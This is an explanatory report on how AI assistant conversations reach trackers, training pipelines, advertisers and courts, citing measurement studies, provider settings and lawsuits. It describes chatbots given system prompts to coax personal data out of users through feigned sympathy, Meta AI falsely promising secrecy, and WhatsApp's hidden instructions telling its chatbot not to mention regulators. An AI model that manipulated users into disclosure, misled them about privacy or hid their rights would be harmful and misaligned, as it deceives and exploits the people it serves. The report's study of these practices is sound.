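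The page title on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes", which reveals that somebody looked at running shoes. An assistant titles each chat by summarising what the user asked. A question about mattresses and a bad back might become "Mattress for chronic back pain". Many assistants show this title in a sidebar and also use it as the page title, so a tracker that reports page titles reports what the conversation is about.

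Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, a paper accepted for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, trace how the title can then become attached to a person:

1. The user creates an account. The tracker's code is watching the sign-up form, copies the email address and sends it to the tracking company, which can store it with an identifier for that browser, such as a cookie.
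2. The user asks a question. The assistant answers and generates a title for the chat.
3. The user opens a different chat, or does something else that the tracker counts as a page visit. The tracker reads the title and sends it with the same identifier.
4. The tracking company now holds an email address and a chat title under one identifier, and can join them.

Users would have trouble noticing these reports, which the browser sends in the background. Even someone who opened the browser's developer tools would have to find them among hundreds of other requests. Bekos and colleagues counted 540 outgoing requests for an average prompt on a general-purpose assistant, 118 of them to trackers.

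### Counting the leaks

To find out how often this happens, Bekos and colleagues tested the websites of 42 assistants between 6 and 20 May 2026. Twenty-five were general-purpose and 17 specialised in education, health or law. They opened accounts, asked one ordinary question and one more sensitive one, and moved between the two chats. On general assistants, they asked about the weather and then for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. On health services, they described anxiety and asked about medication in one of the questions. They recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the exact prompt, the chat title and the email address.

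The researchers found that 21 of the 42 AI assistants they tested sent chat titles to outside trackers, and nine of these also sent the user's exact words. Both totals include iAsk twice because they tested its main site and its "companion" mode separately.

| What trackers received | General-purpose assistants (25) | Education, health and law (17) |
|---|---|---|
| The chat title | 13 | 8 |
| The exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
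| The chat title and, somewhere, the email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both, at the same company | 8 | 7 |
| Both, with a visible link between them | 6 | 2 |

The bottom two rows matter most for privacy. At 15 platforms, a single company received both the conversation data and the email address, but how easily it could link them varied. Writesonic, You.com and AI Lawyer sent both in the same request, which linked them directly. Another five sent them separately under a shared identifier. At the remaining seven, including Kimi and PolyBuzz, the researchers saw no shared identifier, so the company would have to guess the link from something like the user's internet address.

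Some platforms sent the email address as a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for a given address. Hashing offers limited protection because a company that already knows the address can compute its hash and look for a match.

Google received more than 40% of all tracker requests from the general-purpose assistants, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70%. A company whose trackers run on several assistants can recognise the same person on each, so switching assistants may not reduce tracking much.

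The specialised services varied more than the totals suggest. Of the eight that sent titles, five were for education, two for law and one for health. The health service, iAsk's companion mode, sent a tracker the researchers' sentence about feeling anxious and sleeping badly, word for word. Among education platforms, SciSpace alone sent about 80% of the requests that carried a user's title, prompt or email address.

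These measurements show what left the browser, but not what Google, Meta or anyone else did with a chat title after receiving it. Some recipients may have discarded the titles or never looked at them. The researchers also clicked "accept" on every cookie notice and tested from one location in the eastern United States, using free accounts and websites, not mobile apps. The conference's reviewers were concerned that the paper relied on few sessions.

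One session is enough to prove that a platform sent a title, but not to compare amounts of leakage. Several assistants leaked far more often when the test account used a Gmail address, but the researchers say that this needs a separate study. With so few sessions, they could also have missed occasional leaks, so the count of 21 may be too low for the conditions they tested.

They also counted only data that went to outside companies. A Google tracker on Gemini or a Meta tracker on Meta AI would not have counted, because the assistant's provider also runs the tracker. The absence of Gemini and Meta AI from the list is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the absence of an assistant whose provider has no tracking business.

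### A list of permitted domains is weak evidence

A quicker way to look for trackers is to read a site's content security policy, which lists the outside domains that the browser may load code from or send data to. Bekos and colleagues found 66 outside domains in You.com's policy, 57 in QuillBot's and 56 in Claude's.

You.com and QuillBot were among the 21 platforms that sent chat titles to trackers, but Claude was not. A site's list of domains it permits connections to may include a domain because the site uses it for payments or for loading images, or because somebody forgot to remove it. Only a recording of the traffic can show that the site sent data to a listed domain.

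### Why it happens, and whether anyone meant it to

Recorded traffic shows what a tracker sent but not how it obtained the text, so in a second experiment Bekos and colleagues used a modified Chromium browser that logs every action a script takes on a page. They repeated five actions separately: sending a prompt, opening an earlier chat, deleting a chat, scrolling and clicking an unrelated button.

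By then ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers, so the experiment could not include either platform. In the first experiment, ChatGPT had sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, and Grok had sent Google titles without email addresses. The researchers also left out two companion apps, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, whose chat titles were just the characters' names, leaving nine general-purpose platforms.

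All nine assistants sent the title to a tracker when the user opened an earlier chat. Only six sent it when the user submitted a prompt, because on the other three the tracker made its report before the assistant had finished writing the title. An earlier study by Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbots with a single prompt each, a method that misses titles sent only when the user reopens a chat.

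On eight of the nine platforms, at least one tracker read the page title with a standard command that works on any website. Meta's tracker used a slightly different command to get the same title. Neither needed instructions specific to AI chats, so Bekos and colleagues describe much of the capture as inadvertent. The tracking companies wrote tools for ordinary websites, the AI providers installed them with ordinary settings, and the page titles happened to contain people's questions.

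Some trackers collected more than chat titles. Microsoft Clarity is a session-replay tool, which lets a website's owner watch a reconstruction of what a visitor did. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it read the prompt from the text box before the assistant had produced a title. On Manus, the analytics tool Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including chat titles in the sidebar. You.com put the user's prompt into the page's web address, so any tracker that reported the address also reported the prompt. Deleting a chat on Writesonic triggered another report of its title.

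"Inadvertent" fairly describes the mechanism, but it is less certain that it describes what the companies knew, because the study covered only the code and not the people who installed it. Analytics tools normally show website owners a list of their most visited pages by title, so a provider that read its own reports could have seen the titles of its users' chats. A provider that chose to put prompts in web addresses should have expected trackers to collect the prompts, because trackers have always collected addresses.

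The privacy policies partly support the innocent explanation. The policies that Bekos and colleagues read generally described trackers in the usual terms, as tools for counting page views and clicks, without acknowledging that a page view on an assistant can contain part of a conversation. Several providers stated that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising while advertising trackers on their sites were collecting chat titles. These statements misled users. The providers may have been lying, but a company that had never checked what its trackers sent could have written the same thing in good faith.

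The providers have less excuse now than they did in May, because the researchers notified every platform where they still found a leak. A provider that has received this evidence and leaves the leak in place does so by choice. TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to the relevant staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it.

The repairs do not seem difficult, as TheLawGPT, ChatGPT and Grok have shown. A provider could give the page a fixed title such as "Chat" and keep the descriptive one in the sidebar, but tools like Clarity and Amplitude would still read the rest of the page. Bekos and colleagues suggest making titles vaguer and using analytics tools that measure use without collecting what people write.

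### Cookie choices and open links

Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies, so their figures cannot show whether refusing them would have helped. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined that question in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*. The team, mostly from the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, studied nine leading assistants under different cookie settings, subscription types and privacy controls.

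All nine used at least one outside advertising or tracking service, and the researchers identified 44 outside organisations in total. Some trackers became active only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. Declining these cookies therefore reduces the number of companies that can receive data, though some tracking may happen anyway.

The study also covered phone apps. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed something derived from the conversation, such as its web address, title, prompts or screenshots. They often sent it with a lasting identifier for the user. Websites and apps of the same service used substantially different trackers, so finding no disclosure in one does not rule it out in the other.

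Assistants often give each chat its own web address, and some let users share a chat by sending a link. The team also found that several providers did not check who was opening such a link, so anyone with the address could read the conversation. Trackers routinely collect page addresses. If one of those addresses opens without a login, the tracking company can read every message in the chat, not just a five-word summary.

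Oliveira and colleagues describe what the links make possible, which does not establish that any company has used them to read conversations. But a user who refuses to let a tracker see a chat's title gains little if the chat's address gives the tracker access to the rest. A provider can fix this by requiring a login, or by keeping chats private until the user shares them. The researchers reported their findings to the providers and to European data protection authorities.

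Like Bekos and colleagues, they found that at least half of the websites disclosed part of the conversation or a pointer to it, although the two teams chose different services and counted slightly different things. Neither figure is an estimate for all assistants, because both teams picked services for their popularity or subject matter.

### Knowledge, consent and purpose

Urban differs most clearly from the providers with leaking trackers in how much it must have known. It wrote a separate script for each of the leading assistants, so it must have intended to copy conversations, and its policy shows that it knew they would contain sensitive material. A provider with a standard tracker on its site may have known only that it was counting visits. The provider is still responsible for checking what the tracker sends, since it chose the tracker and designed the page, and users cannot check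 this on its behalf.

The two cases differ less on consent. Urban showed new users a prompt that described AI chats as part of a protective feature. Providers with trackers showed a cookie notice or a policy about page views. In each case the user might have clicked "accept", but nobody had plainly told them that another company would receive part of what they wrote. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient of the information changed, and the user's agreement did not cover the new recipient. Refusing was easier with trackers, since a user who declines cookies can usually keep using the assistant, whereas Urban's users had to give up the VPN.

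The purposes also differ. Urban set out to collect conversations and planned to use them commercially, whereas a provider installs trackers to measure traffic and advertising. That work doesn't require chat titles, so the leaks exceed the provider's own needs and would be easy to stop. However, the tracking companies have their own interests, and the measurements of these leaks do not show whether chat titles sent to Google or Meta influence the advertisements someone sees.

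For the person who asked about back pain, having their exact question linked to their email address is a serious exposure, whether a data broker planned it or a web developer overlooked it. Urban's add-on copied both sides of every conversation, while most leaking trackers received only titles. Users can block trackers with another add-on, which Bekos and colleagues confirm would have prevented the leaks they saw. But users would have to choose it carefully, because one of the four products that Koi caught copying conversations was an ad blocker.

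## How providers collect more than users expect

Users send their conversations directly to the provider, so it does not need an add-on or a tracker to obtain them. The provider has to process a question about back pain to answer it, but it does not have to keep the question for years, train later models on it, let a contractor read it or use it to choose an advertisement. Whether it does any of these things depends largely on settings that many users never open.

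### The default that most people keep

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025) concluded that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all trained their models on users' chats by default. They examined 28 documents from the six American companies. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to notices and help pages, and opened accounts to find any other documents that new users would see. They then coded the documents by hand, mainly against California's privacy law.

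The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova assistant. When a company wrote that it "may" train on something, the researchers assumed that it did unless the company explicitly ruled this out. They studied only what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what the companies did.

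Most people leave a default setting alone, as they do a pre-ticked box, particularly when changing it makes no visible difference. ChatGPT looks the same whether training on a user's chats is on or off, so nothing prompts the user to check the setting.

OpenAI labels the switch that lets it train on users' conversations "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues call this "guiltshaming" because the wording makes refusal look selfish. The label is much milder than Cute AI's "still leave cruelly", and OpenAI explains beside the switch that it will train on the user's content. But the label describes only the benefits, and someone skimming the menu could easily miss that the switch concerns their private conversations.

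OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft told users that a wider range of conversations would help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. These benefits are plausible, but King and colleagues object that the companies describe them without mentioning the risks, such as a model memorising personal details and repeating them to somebody else. Users also can't estimate what they are risking, because it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one chat on a model.

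King and colleagues recommend that companies ask people to opt in. Companies would probably get much less data that way, because people tend to keep the default setting. That is a drawback if the data improves the product, but it also means that companies now rely on data from people who never made a choice.

OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise or Edu customers unless they opt in. These organisations are more likely than individuals to have someone who reads the contract. For individuals, OpenAI turns training on by default, even if they pay for Plus or Pro. King and colleagues' description of a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy is therefore only partly accurate, because the default depends on whether the customer is an organisation or an individual.

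### Settings at five providers

The OpenAI and Google entries below come from the companies' help pages: OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The other three come from King and colleagues and are older, so those companies may have changed their settings since.

| Provider and date | Trains on chats unless the user acts | How long it keeps chats | How to refuse training |
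|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes, on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Four steps on the website |
| Google, October 2026 | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Turn off "Keep activity" |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes | Five years, or 30 days if the user refuses training | Opt-out available |
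| Meta, May 2025 | Yes | "As long as we need it" | No clear route |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes | For a limited time | Opt-out available |

To opt out at OpenAI, users open the account menu, select Settings and then Data controls, and turn off a switch. These four steps take a few seconds, so the main obstacle is knowing that the switch exists. King and colleagues recorded whether the other companies offered an opt-out, but not how many steps it took. They were also inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in their table but writing elsewhere that the company gave no clear route. Google's current notice does give one. Joshi and colleagues reported that Meta still did not let users opt out a year later.

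Opting out of training also covers less than a user might assume. OpenAI applies the choice only to new conversations, and if a user later rates an answer thumbs up or down, it may train on the whole conversation. Google makes a similar exception for feedback, which can include the previous 24 hours of chats, probably more than a user expects to share by rating one answer.

Users lose more by opting out of training at Google than at OpenAI. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep activity" also loses the connection to Google Workspace, so the assistant can no longer look things up in her email. Google doesn't need to train on her chats to find an email, so it is using one switch for two separate decisions. OpenAI now separates training from chat history and states that opting out does not delete or hide saved chats. This should prevent losses like that of the researcher who lost two years of work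 after turning off "data consent".

Google makes an exception to its default for voice recordings and video from Gemini Live, its spoken mode, and uses them to improve its services only if the user turns that on. Written transcripts of the same conversations follow the "Keep activity" setting instead, so they get less protection than the recordings.

### What goes into training, and who reads it

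Microsoft was the only one of the six companies to describe removing names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training. The others may do this too, but King and colleagues found no such commitment in the documents. Removing a name does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described their job, town and illness.

Some companies combine chats with data from their other products. Meta wrote that it also trained on posts, photos and captions, though not private messages. Joshi and colleagues point out that this includes material Meta collected before Meta AI existed. Someone who posted a family photo years earlier could not have taken AI training into account.

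King and colleagues also report that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only if teenagers opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because they accepted users from the age of 13 and did not describe treating younger users differently. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the evidence is much weaker than a stated policy would be.

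People also read some of the conversations. Google uses reviewers, including outside contractors, to judge whether Gemini's answers were accurate or harmful. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors. If the user deletes a chat that a reviewer has already seen, Google keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years. Turning off "Keep activity" stops reviews meant to improve Google's services, but not reviews for safety.

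Disconnecting a chat from an account protects the user less if the chat contains identifying details. Contractors who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person. Google advises users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning is honest, but following it means holding back from a product people use for medical and family questions.

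### When a chat informs an advertisement

Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads, and promises to tell them clearly if this changes. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans may see ads selected partly from what they are discussing. If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memories to select ads.

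Turning personalisation off stops ChatGPT from using past chats and memories to choose ads, but it still uses the current conversation. Someone who asks about mattresses can still get a mattress ad after opting out, which would surprise many people. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks people before personalising their ads, though this may not apply in every region.

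OpenAI now uses conversations for advertising but does not share them with advertisers, who receive only totals such as views and clicks. It does not place ads near conversations about health or politics. Free users can remove ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools.

King and colleagues found that Microsoft trained AI on people's interactions with its ads, so data can also move from advertising to the assistant. They did not compare the companies on advertising.

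### When the terms change

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on conversations with Claude only if the user had opted in. In August it announced that it would train on them unless the user refused, and it asked people to choose on a screen where the toggle was already set to "on". Anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the toggle agreed to training. Anthropic was the last of the six companies to drop opt-in.

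Asking people directly is better than editing a policy page and hoping they notice. King and colleagues found that most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to the separate notices where they often put the details on AI. Anthropic at least asked its users to choose. But a preset toggle has the same fault as a pre-ticked box, because the company cannot tell who agreed and who accepted the setting just to get back to work.

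Anthropic also tied training to storage. If users allowed training, the company could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Some people would help improve Claude but would not want their chats stored that long, and they could not choose this because a single toggle controlled both.

In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see. It had presented the plan in October as an improvement to recommendations. A question to Meta AI about back pain could then influence what the same person sees on Instagram. Some users may benefit slightly from more relevant ads, but Meta benefits much more reliably because it earns its money from advertising.

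People had given the information for another purpose, as with the phone numbers that Facebook collected for security. Meta was less secretive about this change, which it announced in advance. But an announced change can still be hard to refuse, and people who rely on WhatsApp or Instagram to reach friends and family cannot easily switch to a competitor.

### Chats that look private

When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI they had a secret and pressed it for a promise, it promised that it "won't tell a soul". This was one exchange, and the tester invited the playful tone. The assurance was still false, because Meta stores the conversation, can train on it and has paid contractors to read some chats.

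It may be that nobody at Meta wrote or approved that sentence, but the company can test how its assistant responds when users confide in it and train it to describe accurately who can see what they share. Users who want to know whether a chat is private are quite likely to ask the assistant.

Buttons can give the same false impression. In 2025, many Meta AI users pressed "share" without realising that this made their conversations visible to anyone who browsed the app's public feed. They may have meant to send them to only one person or a few. Although they had technically chosen to publish, "share" opens a list of contacts on most phones, so a person sharing a medical question would expect to pick who receives it.

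Other companies did this too. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared, then withdrew the feature after public criticism. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared Nova chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed. Each company could easily have put a label such as "Anyone can find this" beside the share button.

### What happens when a chatbot asks

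Defaults and misleading buttons affect what happens to information people have already typed, but an assistant can also get them to type more. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues measured this in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (USENIX Security, 2025) by building chatbots instructed to collect personal details.

They wrote four system prompts:

- The benign version contained no instruction to collect anything.
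- The direct version told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information at every turn.
- The "user-benefits" version told it to help with the user's request first and then ask.
- The reciprocal version added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances of confidentiality.

Each prompt ran on three open models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Mistral, for a total of 12 chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to the chatbots, 40 to 45 to each, and did not reveal the study's full purpose until afterwards. Participants talked about whatever they liked and then answered questions about trust and privacy. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, and its results closely matched those of a researcher who checked 60 conversations by hand.

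All three collecting strategies obtained significantly more personal information than the benign version. More than 90% of the people who used these chatbots disclosed something personal. In a separate comparison, the team offered people a form before the chat, asking for personal data in exchange for a more personalised experience. Only 24% disclosed any, and 6% filled in every item, while over 80% of chatbot users responded to every request.

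The large gap came from combining a conversation with instructions to keep asking for personal information. Conversation alone does not explain it, since most users of the benign chatbot, which rarely asked, disclosed almost nothing. The form also came before people had received any help, which may have made it easier to skip.

The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most data, but participants rated both as riskier for their privacy. Some gave false names or refused to name their city, and one wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated".

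The reciprocal chatbot collected less data than those two, but people trusted it about as much as the benign one and were no more likely to report giving it false information. They found its questions relevant, and none reported feeling uncomfortable, although a few thought its stories inauthentic. A company that wants accurate data without complaints would find this version the most useful. It is also the hardest for users to resist, because its sympathy hides the reason for the questions.

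The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which are less alarming than medical records. The participants were in a paid study and might have been more guarded or more open with a commercial product. The larger Llama model obtained more information than the two smaller ones, so newer models may obtain even more, though the researchers did not test any.

Zhan and colleagues show that a provider could easily give its assistant such instructions, since one system prompt was enough, but they do not show that any provider does so. An operator can write a system prompt without technical training, and OpenAI's GPT Store alone offered more than three million custom chatbots at the time of the study.

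### Hidden instructions at WhatsApp

In October 2026, WhatsApp, which Meta owns, accidentally revealed its instructions to a chatbot. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes text that was in the code of WhatsApp's help pages but never appeared on the screen. Saltman's company, Redact, sells software for deleting personal data, so it benefits from publicity about privacy failures. But it saved copies of the pages, and the Internet Archive independently holds copies that contain the notes.

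Redact read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were routine, such as notes on which page covers a given question. One protected users by barring the chatbot from suggesting that they enter a false age.

Two blocks concerned people's legal rights. WhatsApp users can delete an account only in the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number can't delete it. On the visible help page, WhatsApp explained that it generally deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. Below this, it hid an instruction to the chatbot: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority". WhatsApp also told the chatbot not to suggest that the company could delete the account manually.

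The other block applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite or interpret privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It was to refer users to a qualified legal professional for legal matters.

The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) compares these instructions with WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe. In the policy, WhatsApp tells users that they have the right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator, and to have their information erased on request. A European user who asked for help instead of reading the policy might not learn about the regulator.

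WIRED reported Redact's findings on 19 October. WhatsApp told the magazine that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had caused them to appear in the pages. A spokesperson added that the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

There are good reasons for that rule. A chatbot that misinterprets the GDPR could mislead someone about a deadline or a claim, and a company in a dispute has reason to leave legal arguments to lawyers. The rule explains most of the second block but not the first, which applied to anyone locked out of their account, even if they hadn't mentioned the law. Telling a person that a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp already does so in its policy.

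Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions or how many people this affected. WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks from the pages by 18 October. But WhatsApp said the bug was that the instructions had become visible in the code, so the chatbot may still be receiving them.

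## The law on taking conversation data

Most of the law on taking conversation data is older than AI assistants. In the United States, federal law prohibits deceiving consumers and intercepting communications, and California adds stricter rules. In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground to handle personal data, whether or not it has misled anyone.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. A provider that promised not to share data for targeted advertising could not defend itself by showing that it had never checked what its trackers sent.

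A practice can also be unfair even if the company says nothing false. The FTC must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs it. Users can hardly avoid a tracker they cannot see, but injury is harder to prove because most people whose chat titles reached Google or Meta have lost no money and may never notice a consequence.

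The closest precedent for Urban VPN is the FTC's 2024 case against Avast, an antivirus company that promoted its products as protection against online tracking. The FTC alleged that Avast used its add-ons and antivirus software to collect people's browsing histories, and that its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 companies. Avast had promised to share data only in aggregate and anonymous form, but according to the FTC, Jumpshot sold detailed records with a lasting identifier for each browser.

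The FTC called the collection and sale unfair and the promises deceptive. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million, stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, and delete the data it had given Jumpshot and anything Jumpshot had built from it.

Urban also offered a privacy product, had an affiliated data company and promised to remove identifying details. Unlike Avast, it could point to a privacy policy that mentioned AI prompts, but that might not help much. In 2009 the FTC brought a case against Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that tracked almost everything they did online. Sears described the tracking accurately, but only deep in a long licence agreement, and the FTC treated that as deceptive.

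Sears and Avast both settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning, and each order binds only the company that signed it. Users cannot sue under section 5, so they need another law if the FTC does not act against a company.

### What counts as consent in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act provides that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent either. The Act defines a dark pattern mainly by its effect on people's choices. Under the regulations, a company's intent is only one factor, and an interface may be a dark pattern if the company learns that it impairs choice and does not fix it. This approach suits AI assistants well, since a provider may not have planned what its model or trackers do.

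The rule often does not apply, because the Act does not generally require consent. A business can collect and sell adults' data if it gives notice and lets people opt out. It needs consent for some things, such as resuming sales of someone's data after they opt out, or using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A preset training toggle is therefore not automatically unlawful in California. Individuals can sue under the Act only over data breaches, so the state must enforce the rest.

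In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million after California's attorney general accused it of sharing article titles with advertisers. Some titles suggested that the reader had just received a serious diagnosis. The attorney general argued that readers would not expect this use of their data, and that Healthline kept sharing it after some of them had opted out. The case bears directly on AI assistants because a chat title can reveal at least as much about a person as an article title.

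### The exception for a party to the conversation

People who sue usually rely on wiretap law, which offers fixed sums without proof of financial loss. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on behalf of ChatGPT user Amargo Couture, seeks $5,000 per violation under California's Invasion of Privacy Act and up to $10,000 under the federal wiretap statute. With millions of users, the total could be very large.

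The federal statute prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of a communication, but it makes an exception for the parties. Someone on a phone call may record it, or let another person listen, without telling the other side. When a user writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI is a party to the communication, so it can argue that it was free to let Meta and Google receive the conversation.

The exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Bursor & Fisher argue that Meta and Google committed a further wrong when they linked Couture's data to profiles they already held. A federal judge accepted similar reasoning in Brown v. Google in 2021. Other judges have rejected it, reasoning that a company collecting data to make money does not have the purpose of committing a tort.

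California's statute is stricter because it requires the consent of everyone in the conversation and prohibits helping an outsider to listen. OpenAI cannot eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of, so Couture accuses it of helping Meta and Google to eavesdrop.

This works only if the tracking company is an outsider. Defendants compare such software to a tape recorder, which belongs to the party using it. Some judges accept the comparison unless the software company uses the recording for its own purposes, while others reject it if the company is merely capable of doing so. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in August 2025. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that a second California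 court did the same that November, in a case about software that analyses customer calls. If Meta used the chat data for its own advertising business, as Couture alleges, it would be an outsider on either test. The answer is less clear for an analytics company that only counts visits for its customer.

An add-on such as Urban's is different because it is not a party to the conversation and the provider did not install it. Under federal law the user's consent alone would be enough, so the dispute would be about whether she gave it. California's statute also requires the provider's consent so, read literally, it would bar an add-on from copying Claude's replies unless Anthropic agreed, even if the user had knowingly consented.

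### Four suits over conversations and browsing

| Suit and filing date | Accusation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Noel v. Perplexity, Meta and Google, 31 March 2026 | Perplexity sent conversations to Meta and Google, even in Incognito mode | Noel withdrew it on 1 May and may file again |
| Couture v. OpenAI, 13 May 2026 | OpenAI sent queries and identifying data to Meta and Google | OpenAI asked the judge on 19 August to dismiss the amended complaint |
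| Libiran v. Perplexity, 27 November 2026 | Perplexity's Comet browser sent page addresses after users turned off history access | Newly filed |
| Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security, 3 December 2026 | Urban copied conversations as they happened | Newly filed |

None of the four lawsuits has produced a ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law. Noel withdrew his before any defendant had answered it. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) quotes a security commentator who thought the withdrawal was tactical, because courts had rejected similar claims where the data was not "in transit". Perplexity may also face cases in private arbitration, which usually produces no public ruling. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow has been looking for account holders with possible claims for arbitration.

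OpenAI's main defence is that users consented. It argues that it tells users in its terms and privacy policy that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI also describes the trackers as ordinary analytics and marketing tools, and points out that Couture accepted Facebook's and Google's terms too, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026).

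In response, Couture's amended complaint quotes OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" and accuses the company of encouraging people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise share only with a doctor or close friend, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). OpenAI replies that its policies make no exception for health or financial information. Judge Marilyn Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November.

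Courts have not agreed on how much a policy can authorise. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* describes a suit that failed because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account. Batt (2026), in *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*, argues that California's wiretap statute requires users to knowingly agree to the particular disclosure, and that clicking on a general privacy policy might not be enough. Batt works for Tech Justice Law, which brings cases against technology companies, but she concedes that a provider could defeat all of Noel's claims by plainly asking users for consent. Most users would probably refuse to send their conversations to Meta, which may be why providers prefer to rely on the policy.

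The statutes also protect only the "contents" of a communication. Federal law defines these as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which covers a title like "Mattress for chronic back pain". Bekos and colleagues tested ChatGPT in the month Couture sued and found that ChatGPT sent chat titles to Meta but only email addresses to Google. An email address identifies the user without revealing what the user asked, so these measurements support Couture's claim about Meta better than her claim about Google.

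In the Comet case, it is harder to establish that the data taken counts as the contents of a communication. Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026) describes the allegation that one built-in add-on watches the active tab and passes each new address to another, which sends it to Perplexity with identifiers for the device and visitor. This allegedly happens on every page until the user starts a conversation with the assistant in that tab. Perplexity is not a party when someone reads a bank's website, so the party exception should help it less than it helps OpenAI. But a federal appeals court held in 2014 that a page's address is not in itself contents, although search terms inside the address may be. The complaint therefore stresses that Comet sent full addresses, including any search terms.

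Timing also matters, because interception means obtaining a message while it is travelling. Urban's script fits that description closely, since it copied prompts and replies as the page exchanged them with the provider. A tracker that reads a title when the user reopens an old chat fits it poorly, because the original message arrived long before. Plaintiffs have had some success with claims about faster trackers. Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that a claim against an online pharmacy survived a bid to dismiss it because the plaintiff alleged that Meta learned what he wrote before the pharmacy did.

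Nine months earlier, the same judge had dismissed a suit in which patients of another online clinic could not support their claim that the clinic shared their data with Google and Meta (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Meta Beat Consumer Lawsuit Over Drug-Data Collection*, 2025). A suit accusing Google of reading people's email and chats through Gemini was also dismissed, though the judge let the plaintiffs try again with more detail, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. Recorded traffic like that collected by Koi and by Bekos and colleagues should help plaintiffs support such claims.

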